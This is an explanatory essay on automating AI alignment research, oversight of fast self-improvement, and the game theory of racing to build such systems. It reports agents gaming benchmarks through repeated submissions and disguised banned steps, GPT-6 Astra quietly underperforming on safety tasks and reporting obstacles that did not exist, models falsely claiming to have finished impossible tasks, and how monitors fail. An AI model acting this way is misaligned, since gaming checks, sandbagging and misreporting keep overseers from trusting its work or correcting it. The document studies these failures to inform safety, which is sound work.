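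The correct labels were on a separate server, but agents could infer them from the PGR. An agent could submit predictions as often as it liked, so it could change one prediction and see whether the PGR rose. Agents did this for the examples they were least sure of. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting points, kept the copy that happened to score best, and used it to train the next batch.

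Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to cheat on, yet they predicted none of these hacks, and when they patched one the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected, but the unlimited feedback probably still inflated the 0.97, and the scores on mathematics and code are a better guide. Separate test data did not always expose shortcuts. Some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on harder problems, because those problems contained the same patterns.

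### Ten known faults

The August 2026 follow-up by Chen and colleagues had stronger defences. In that study, AI agents found new training methods that reduced ten known faults in small open models. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and could not revise the paper after seeing the result. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and disqualified it if its general abilities had declined. The scoring formula gave zero to any method that failed to improve even one of the benchmarks.

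The best methods closed between 26 per cent (for flattery) and 96 per cent (for reward hacking) of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. The improvement also showed in almost all audits with Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations designed to provoke misconduct. It did not generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to optimise instead of several.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several runs, while the six human ideas averaged 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure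 for each fault is the best of roughly 150 attempts. So the study shows how effective automated trial and error is once someone has built a good way to score the results, but it is much weaker evidence about research judgement. Still, starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results, which counts against the expectation that human insight would be the limiting factor.

The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format or tried to disguise a banned step. None of the 39 became a reported method. However, the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and may share their blind spots. The agents also tended to mention their cheating in their written reasoning, which made it easier to detect, but Anthropic warns that this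 may not last.

Another experiment came close to the plan's basic step. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten faults at once in a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

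That is a striking result for a weaker model, but this time the agent was optimising its Petri score, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test. No one checked whether the improvement survived more reinforcement learning, when models often learn to cheat. All ten faults also already had a measure, and the agents would have nothing to improve against if a fault were new or very rare.

### An agent that quietly did less

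A reliable score also shows when an agent isn't trying. Without one, people may not notice, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the company's November 2026 report, which found that on safety tasks Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the same findings, adds that one researcher's project made no progress for days until they switched to another model.

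OpenAI then wrote pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra met about 10 per cent of the hidden criteria in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the capabilities version. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. Excessive caution is the simplest explanation, since much of this research involves work that looks suspicious, such as training a model to evade a monitor. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. When OpenAI excluded every attempt in which Astra's reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank from 6 points to 0.75. Even if Astra meant well, safety research would slow down relative to capabilities research,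 and people might give up on a method that works because an agent reported that it didn't.

### Honest agents and undetected errors

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if every agent works hard and none is scheming. Their main concern is tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is judging how much researchers can infer about a system's aim from a good score on an honesty test. Researchers cannot settle this by giving a potentially dangerous system the chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on proxies and judge how relevant each one is.

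Human researchers also make mistakes about such things. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, and they changed their minds only after decisive experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. Science recovers from such errors because later work exposes them. But if a safety assessment is wrong, the first clear sign could be harm done by the approved system.

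Errors in AI research may also be harder to find. Suppose that reviewers would notice 90 of every 100 errors in an agent's reports, and that training on their ratings removes 99 per cent of those and none of the rest. About 11 errors remain, but reviewers would miss 10 of them, so the reports look almost perfect to them. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce more research than anyone has time to read carefully.

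Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models already misreport difficult work. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29 per cent of samples. The testers could easily catch these false reports because they knew the tasks were impossible, but in open research nobody knows in advance whether a task is possible.

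### Ten findings that rest on one assumption

Correct findings can also add up to a wrong assessment. Suppose a developer initially thinks a new agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Ten studies then each produce a result that is three times as likely if the agent is safe as if it is unsafe. If the studies are independent, the developer can multiply these ratios, and the odds of safety are 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. But if the studies all rest on one assumption, such as a particular theory of how models acquire their character, together they may be no stronger evidence than a single study, which would make the odds only 3 to 1. The chance that the agent is unsafe would then be 1 in 4 rather than about 1 in 59,000, even though the individual results are the same.

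In practice, the developer will not know whether the studies share a flaw. Suppose each study has a 90 per cent chance of a favourable result if the agent is safe and a 30 per cent chance if it is unsafe, unless a shared flaw makes every result favourable either way.

| Chance of a shared flaw | Odds of safety after ten favourable studies |
|---|---|
| None | 59,049 to 1 |
| 1% | about 35 to 1 |
| 10% | about 4 to 1 |

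Even a small chance that the studies share a flaw undermines almost everything they seem to have established, and more studies of the same kind would make matters worse. With a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, a hundred favourable results would leave the odds that the agent is safe roughly even. A safe agent should have produced about ten unfavourable results by then, so a perfect record mostly suggests that something is wrong with the studies.

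Automation makes shared flaws more likely, because copies of one model have the same weights and learned from the same data. Ten papers by ten copies are more like ten papers by one person than papers by ten different people. Bowkis and colleagues add that a link between studies can appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it could not do so fails at once. A developer could make the evidence easier to combine by asking an agent to pick the few most important studies, but the whole assessment would then depend on that agent's choice. Safety engineers sometimes map which evidence depends on which assumptions, but they can only map the assumptions they have thought of.

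### Research that experiments can check

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful because much safety research resembles ordinary science. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. For some research, they only need to see whether a number such as PGR has gone up. In the experimental sciences, they test claims against new data, which has worked well. In philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, they can only think and argue, and many disagreements last for centuries. Experimental work on AI even has advantages over biology, since researchers can run experiments at computer speed and have unusually good access to a model's internals.

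Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental research first, then use it to find better ways of checking the rest. For instance, agents could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of help enable people to find them. The first automated researchers would only need to match the best human experts. Building them should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence directly, and is probably much easier. Companies that want reliable AI for medicine or engineering will have to solve many of the same problems in checking its work, so safety researchers won't have to do all of this work themselves.

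Carlsmith concedes that the comparison with commercial research is limited. A company can try again when a flawed idea ruins a training run, but that may not be possible after a flawed safety assessment. Carlsmith also accepts that combining varied evidence into a judgement of risk is partly conceptual work, and the main disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is about this step. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can make that judgement for the first human-level agents without major conceptual advances, while Bowkis and colleagues think this is where a fatal error is most likely to go unnoticed. The August experiment supports Carlsmith on experimental research. Neither of Anthropic's experiments required an agent to combine evidence into an overall assessment, so they don't help settle the disagreement.

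### Training on tasks that people can check

One way to prepare agents for tasks that people can't check is to train them on similar tasks that people can check, and rely on the skill to generalise. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design new experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict the results of bad tests.

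Carlsmith suggests studying generalisation in steps. Researchers could train an agent on physics problems of difficulty 1, check how well it does at difficulty 2, and use the result to predict how it will do at difficulty 3, where they cannot judge the answers. This works if the agent has learned to give correct answers. If it has learned to give answers that look correct to its graders, it will do just as well at difficulties 1 and 2, where the graders can recognise wrong answers, and then give wrong answers at difficulty 3.

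Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will help, because a method that worked in every field could train agents to judge vaguer work. But researchers can calculate a PGR only when they already have the correct labels. They have none for the tasks that matter most, so they would have to trust the method there without being able to measure how well it works. To justify that trust, they would need either a theory of generalisation good enough to predict what a model will do or some other way of judging the work.

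### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the attempt to help weaker supervisors check stronger systems, usually with help from AI. The best-known method is debate, in which two AIs argue about an answer and a person decides which is right. Suppose one AI makes an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The other AI says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and after about ten rounds the judge has only one step to check. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises theoretical work showing that a judge with limited abilities can check complex claims this way with far less effort than solving the problem would take.

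Debate fails when a dishonest debater builds a long argument whose flaw neither side can locate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a new form of debate with guarantees that hold even in the worst case. These guarantees apply only to sufficiently stable problems, roughly those where small errors about the parts of an argument do not change its conclusion.

Debate also has some experimental support. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites studies in which judges were more accurate after hearing two AI debaters than after consulting a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cautions that most of the favourable results come from tests in which the judge could not see the source material. Debaters can help such a judge simply by quoting it. People judging superhuman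 research would instead have all the material but be unable to understand it.

Some parts of a safety assessment also still need judgement after the question has been split up, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a much larger one. Combining the parts is hard too, because they are probabilities, not steps in a deductive argument whose conclusion is true if every step is true. If ten claims each have a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 60 per cent if they are independent, but it can be anything from 50 to 95 per cent depending on how they are related. Judges could therefore assess every claim perfectly and still not know the overall probability. Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing method of oversight handles this problem satisfactorily.

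They suggest developing better ones on problems with known answers, such as research projects that finished after an agent's training data ends. One team could also tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team could try to find them with AI assistance. This would at least show which kinds of error get past the reviewers.

### The last human contribution

Conitzer objects to the plan's final stage, in which AI does all of the research. Building the system that takes over would be people's last piece of alignment work, so Conitzer considers fully automated alignment research close to a contradiction in terms. After that, people would have no further say in whether the combined system's aim is good for humanity. Conitzer doubts that they could do this last piece well without yet having a clear picture of what might go wrong, and calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".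 One possible exception is a system that could simulate people faithfully and consult the simulations. Nobody can build such a system, and simulations based on what an AI has learned about people would be only as good as that learning.

The objection is convincing against a complete handover, but Carlsmith's proposal does not require one. People could let the agents work without waiting for approval, review the results as they appear, and step in when they find a problem. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the measures, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. Both arrangements let people correct errors from outside the line of successors. If people gave up that role, only the agents could keep inherited errors shrinking from one generation to the next, and nobody could check that they did.

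## Keeping people able to check and stop a faster process

People can correct a line of successors from outside only if they finish examining each system before it starts work on the next. Suppose a full audit takes six weeks. If a new system arrives every six months, the auditors have about twenty weeks left to investigate anything odd. If one arrives every month, they must shorten the audit or skip it for some systems. Hiring more auditors helps with reading code and running tests, but some faults take time to appear. The customer-service agent that learned to grant bad refunds behaved consistently for 50 rounds, and extra auditors watching those rounds would have seen nothing wrong.

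Approval also provides little control if the reviewer has no time to consider each change. A reviewer who approves 200 changes in an eight-hour day spends an average of less than two and a half minutes on each. A script that approved everything would have let the same 200 changes through. Approval gives people control only if the reviewer understands a change well enough to find a reason to refuse it, and if the change can't take effect until the reviewer has decided.

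### How fast the process runs now

The best measurement so far comes from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and the study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's November report at length (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR tracked the company's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. The models climbed the index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

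The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An earlier estimate, which left out the newest models, was 1.7. METR also used interviews with about 15 staff, internal surveys, and figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency. From all of this, it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

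METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to the use of AI, but regards that number as very uncertain. If the estimate is right, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.7.

Most of this help comes from AI working as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But by August, Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's measured AI research and development, up from below 1 per cent in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Leading means completing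 most of a task from a high-level prompt, with a person overseeing it.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose how far they depended on the missing evidence. In its summary, METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

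In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez says the strongest public objection to METR's conclusion that progress has roughly doubled in speed comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR relied mainly on evidence that was redacted, not on the published benchmark scores. METR also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks and with some models left out, and almost every version gave a figure near 2. It acknowledges that the earlier rate may have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the change, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to score. The public evidence supports some acceleration on such tasks, but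 accepting a full doubling means trusting METR about the redacted evidence.

Anthropic reported in June that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

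A discussion of a model by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, helps to explain why. If coding takes up half of an engineer's time, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build, then making coding instantaneous would only double output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that AI has sped up the other work too, or that much of the extra code is less valuable. Anthropic does report that its staff now build exploratory tools and fix old problems they would otherwise have left alone. It also says that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

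METR studied only Anthropic, so its figures do not show how fast other companies are moving. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI reports strong progress towards an AI researcher model, which it aims to have by March 2028. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

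### Why checking becomes the slow part

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, then

> overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project needs 80 days of coding and experiments and 20 days of human review. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times faster, they take 8 days, and the project takes 28 days instead of 100, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the coding and experiments took no time, the 20 days of review would remain, so the project could be at most five times as fast.

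| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The law may also reconcile two of METR's findings. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company as a whole was improving its models about twice as fast. If just over half of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest did not change, the whole would go 1.9 times as fast. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, so this is only a possible explanation.

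When the AI does its part of the 100-day project ten times faster, review grows from 20 per cent of the time to 71 per cent. Making the AI's part a hundred times faster instead would save another 7 days, but halving the review would save 10. A manager in a hurry will therefore look to shorten the review first, and the pressure to do so grows as the AI improves.

Companies can also use AI to speed up review. Anthropic found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. People had missed these bugs, so this is an improvement, but the reviewer would still have missed the rest, and it may share the blind spots of the Claude model that wrote the code.

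The share of the work left to people can also change. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unproductive path and asked its models for a better next step. A judge that knew how each session ended preferred the model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. When the researcher's move was strong, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time, so people at their best still have better judgement than the models.

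### Runaway growth or diminishing returns

Whether a process keeps speeding up depends on whether its tools improve faster than its problems get harder. If each generation of AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next generation takes 1.2 times as much research as the last, the time per generation falls by a fifth each round. If the first generation takes 12 months, the fifth takes about 5 and the thirteenth less than one. If each generation instead takes 1.8 times as much research as the last, the time rises by a fifth each round, and the fifth generation takes about 25 months, even though AI is doing more of the work.

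Recursion is strong in the first case and weak in the second. AI helps to build better AI in both, but only strong recursion keeps shortening the time to the next system. One year of doubled speed is consistent with either case. To tell them apart, researchers would have to see the speed-up itself grow over several generations, after allowing for extra staff and computing power.

The argument for strong recursion is that most progress in AI is incremental. People scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic's models have become very good at this work. METR found no serious shortage of computing power, data or algorithmic ideas that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence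 in that finding.

However, growth that looks exponential can level off. Research judgement may not improve with more data and computing power, and Anthropic accepts that the supply of chips, electricity and network capacity could limit the pace. AI can propose experiments quickly, but they still have to wait for machines to run on. METR's finding about computing power does not remove this limit, because Anthropic was using more computing power throughout and METR established only that *faster* growth in computing power was not the cause.

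Developers should not count on either outcome. Even one doubling of speed halves the calendar time available for each check, and nobody has ruled out a larger speedup. The limit on compute also helps the people in charge, because an agent cannot run experiments on machines they refuse to give it.

### Making the process wait for people

The safest default is to make no change until someone approves it. If changes instead go ahead unless someone objects in time, every increase in speed weakens the check. Suppose 12 reviewers each spend 30 hours a week on review, and examining a change properly takes six hours. They can review 60 changes a week. If the system proposes 180 a week, requiring approval will create a queue, which is inconvenient but visible. Without that requirement, the system will install 120 changes a week that nobody has examined.

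People cannot review every change, so developers have to decide which ones need human approval. Automatic tests can check a change that makes a routine faster without altering its outputs. Named reviewers should approve any change to the improvement mechanism, the acceptance rule, the monitoring or the system's access to the outside world. Each new generation of the system should have an overall safety assessment before it starts work on its successor, and another before it gets more computing power or wider access.

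Anthropic's figures for August, reported by Business Today, show how little of its AI agents' work people can see for themselves. About 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform. The company's research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers, or at most one for every 4 million decisions.

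Most of those decisions were surely trivial, and people can examine 50 cases a week properly. But the automatic systems have to choose the right 50. Reviewers could test this by also examining a random sample of the decisions the monitors passed. If they found nothing wrong in 300 decisions, the 3/*n* rule would put the rate of missed problems below 1 per cent, which still allows up to 10 million in a billion. Random samples can expose a monitor that fails often, but planted faults are a better test for rare failures. Newer models are also becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning, so each check may take longer while reviewers have less time for it.

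**Records and rollback.** A faster process leaves more to undo when a fault is found late. If a fault takes 60 days to find, three generations may have inherited it if a new one arrives every 20 days, or twelve if one arrives every 5 days. Developers should therefore limit how many generations they build on a system before its slower tests finish. They also need records that the agents cannot alter. METR's *Updates* summarises an October article arguing that, as AI systems start to cover up misbehaviour, developers should protect the tools that record it as carefully as their most critical security systems.

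Stopping agents also takes practice. At August's average rate, Anthropic's agents would make about 1.3 million decisions during an hour spent finding someone with the authority to halt them. A developer could hold unannounced drills and measure the time from the first alarm until the last agent has stopped and its credentials no longer work.

Outside evaluators have less reason than a company's own staff to approve a system that the company wants to use. They have also found flaws in companies' internal monitoring. In March, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, researchers from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result.

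But an outside study can go out of date before it is finished. METR's study lasted 11 weeks, and at the measured rate Anthropic made about as much progress in that time as it once made in 21 weeks. At least one of the unreleased models, and perhaps two, finished training during the study. Evaluators who stay inside a company could keep up better than occasional visitors, and McCandlish says Anthropic has committed to having some. They would still need the right to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. METR could see most of the evidence, but it had only a partial right to publish and no power to delay anything.

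### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

Before a particular model is at stake, companies can also decide what would make them change course. Anthropic did this for the speed of its own research. Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. By then, Anthropic planned to have much stronger protection against theft of its models and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development.

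The first difficulty was showing whether the company had crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and it did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

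In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company seemed noticeably less confident in that estimate than before, because models had begun to score near the maximum on its best tests.

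In its review of the August report, published alongside its November study, METR concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. The company had written that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated 1.97 from the private numbers. The statement was consistent with that estimate, but it misled readers about how close the company was to 2. With an interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8 around a similar estimate, nobody could have known whether the real figure was above or below 2.

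The definition is also ambiguous. If the threshold refers to the total speed-up, 1.9 almost meets it. If it refers only to the part caused by AI, the figure is about 1.7, based on METR's estimates. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and Anthropic's policy together and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Acting on a forecast is sensible because security takes time to build, and a company that waits for proof will start too late. But Rodriguez notes that Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications, not what it would do next.

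The threshold helped by giving outsiders a definite claim to test, and within three months the company had changed its answer. The threshold did much less to control the process, because crossing it did not automatically slow anything down.

A better threshold would include a rule for handling uncertainty. If the interval keeps the same proportions, a company that waits until the whole interval is above 2 will act when its central estimate reaches about 2.5. One that acts as soon as the top of the interval reaches 2 will do so when its central estimate is about 1.4. The early rule will sometimes impose burdensome precautions unnecessarily, and the late one may leave a very fast process without them. The second mistake is harder to undo, which favours the early rule. The threshold should also specify who takes the measurement, what must happen when the process crosses it, and by what date.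 Without such terms, the people who most want to continue will decide what crossing the threshold means.

### When oversight has become nominal

Oversight can fade without anyone deciding to end it, because reviewers can still approve work after losing track of it. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) observes that people who hand over longer tasks tend to look at progress scores, passing tests and model-written summaries, and to assume that the underlying work is sound as long as these look good. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

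Some signs that reviewers are no longer checking changes properly are easy to measure. They spend less time on each approval even as the changes get larger, and they approve almost everything, including faults planted to test them. The planted faults are the most important evidence, because a low refusal rate may just mean that the proposals are good. Managers could also ask reviewers to predict what a change will do before it is made. If their predictions are no better than guesses, they have not understood what they approved.

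A company can also believe a safeguard is working when it is not. Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover those chats until April 2026. To its credit, the company disclosed the failure itself, but it had gone eleven months without noticing. A daily test of every route into the system, using a harmless message that the filters should block, would probably have exposed the gap within a day.

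The clearest sign that reviewers can stop a change is that a rejected change stays out until someone has dealt with the objection, even if this delays the schedule. A reviewer has no control over a change if the team can send it unchanged to another reviewer, or install it and promise to look into the problem later.

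## Deciding whether to let the process run

Rejecting one bad change leaves the rest of the process running, so someone also has to decide whether the process should run at all. That decision depends partly on an overall safety assessment of the next system, but also on what people stand to gain, what happens if somebody else goes ahead, and what they could learn by waiting.

### A spreadsheet of conditions

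The working group that Conitzer joined in October 2026 was supposed to produce specific, achievable conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. One member could not imagine any reasonable list and dropped out. The others listed conditions in a spreadsheet over two sessions. These ranged from fairly concrete ones, such as fixing weaknesses in computer security, to ambitious ones, such as a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with the good of the world. Someone also asked, seriously in Conitzer's view, for an assurance that the AI would not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

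Conitzer's explanation is that the members imagined different outcomes. One was a much stronger version of today's AI, which would easily prove theorems and break into computers but would affect the physical world only through existing connections. Another was an AI that runs factories and builds robots but still reasons in terms people can follow. The most extreme was an AI whose concepts people can't understand. Asking people what they thought of its decisions would be like asking a dog, which can choose between dinner and the park, whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

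These outcomes call for different precautions. Better computer security is a good defence against a stronger version of today's AI, but not against an AI with its own factories. Human approval of each generation could work in both cases if the reviewers had enough time, but it would be only a formality if nobody could understand the AI.

Some people think that last outcome is impossible because humans can eventually understand anything. Conitzer is less sure, and suggests that quantum physics may already be at the limit of what people can grasp intuitively. A creature with no feel for mechanics might learn to predict the result of every experiment and still never think of the wheel. Anthropic seems to expect a less extreme outcome. In its June essay, it says that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or make an election happen before the constitution allows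 one. But it also admits that it has no good intuitions about a world driven by fast recursive self-improvement.

Conitzer knows of hardly anyone who has thought carefully about which outcome is most likely, or what that depends on. So the group disagreed partly because its members lacked a theory of what they were trying to prevent, and not only because of differences in values or caution, which they could have settled by compromise. Without such a theory, even a very long list of conditions may omit the one that matters.

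### A game with two builders

A company might ignore even a good list if it expected a rival to go ahead. Some people at the event called this a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each party does better by proceeding whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither proceeded. Others disagreed, including Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Conitzer worked out when the description is correct.

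Two parties each decide whether to proceed. Proceeding gives a party a benefit of 1, and every process that runs costs *both* parties an expected damage of *r*. If a catastrophe would cost each party 20 times what it hopes to gain, for instance, a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe makes *r* equal to 1. If the risks of two processes add up, a party's payoffs are:

| | The other proceeds | The other refrains |
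|---|---|---|
| You proceed | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| You refrain | −r | 0 |

Whatever the other party does, proceeding instead of refraining changes your payoff by 1 − *r*, so you do better by proceeding whenever *r* is below 1. But if both proceed, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is a gain only when *r* is below 1/2. Between 1/2 and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At 3/4, for example, both parties proceed and each loses 1/2. Above 1, even a purely self-interested party should refrain.

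Conitzer then makes the opposite assumption, that one process is as dangerous as two. This would be true if such processes either always end in disaster or never do, and nobody knows which. If both parties proceed, each now gets 1 − *r*, and the other payoffs stay the same.

| Expected damage | Risks add up | One process is as dangerous as two |
|---|---|---|
| r below 1/2 | Both proceed and gain | Both proceed and gain |
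| r between 1/2 and 1 | Both proceed and lose | Both proceed and gain |
| r above 1 | Both refrain | Stable if both refrain, and also if both proceed |

The bottom right-hand cell is a coordination game. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but either would give them up if they lived there alone. If one neighbour lights candles anyway, the other gains nothing by abstaining, because the house will burn down or survive regardless. Conitzer thinks the neighbours would most likely end up in this absurd situation gradually, by getting used to lighting tiny candles and keeping the habit when the shops began to sell only huge ones.

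How sure does a party have to be that the other will refrain? If *r* is above 1 and a second process adds no risk, refraining is better as long as

> chance that the other proceeds < 1 − 1/r

With *r* at 1.5, a party should refrain only if it puts the chance that the other will proceed below one in three. With *r* at 10, it should refrain unless it puts that chance above 90 per cent. So a party that thinks the danger is very large needs much less assurance that the other will refrain.

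Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between the two assumptions. If a second process adds half as much risk as the first, the Prisoner's Dilemma covers values of *r* from 2/3 to 1, and the coordination game covers those from 1 to 2. Above 2, a party should refrain even if certain that its rival will go ahead. "They will do it anyway" is therefore a good argument only if one more process adds less danger than benefit.

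### What the game leaves out

Companies automate their research gradually, so there is no single decision to let the process run, though Conitzer points out that people could make the choice sharper by defining a clear red line. The model also assumes that both parties face the same damage and agree about its size. When estimates differ, the most optimistic party decides for everyone. If *r* is really 1.5, and each of ten companies has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistakenly putting it below 1, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them goes ahead.

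Most people are not players. If risks add up and *r* is 0.4, two builders who both proceed gain 0.2 each, while a bystander who shares the danger but not the benefits loses 0.8. Companies can therefore expect to gain from running a process that is a bad bet for humanity.

The largest omission is that a party can wait, and the danger may shrink while it does. Suppose a good outcome is worth 100 and a catastrophe 0, and a year's delay takes 1 per cent off the value of the good outcome. If a year of safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent, going ahead now has an expected value of 90 and waiting has one of about 94. Waiting would still be better if it reduced the risk by only one percentage point. This calculation treats the benefits as long-lasting and shared by everyone, but someone who will die this year of a disease that AI could have cured loses far more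 than 1 per cent from the delay.

### Build it, refuse or wait

The computer scientist Jeff Clune co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to build self-improving AI. *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* gives Clune's three reasons. First, the technology could cure diseases and relieve poverty, and Clune expects these benefits to outweigh the risks. Second, somebody will build it anyway, so people who care about safety should be among the builders. Third, self-improving methods can make AI safer, for example by automatically searching for a model's failures so that developers can fix them.

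The decision depends heavily on the claim that somebody will build the process anyway. A careful builder does some good if it replaces a careless one, or if others copy its methods. If it does neither, it adds another process and pressures other builders to hurry. The claim can also become self-fulfilling, since each company that starts building makes it look more plausible to the next.

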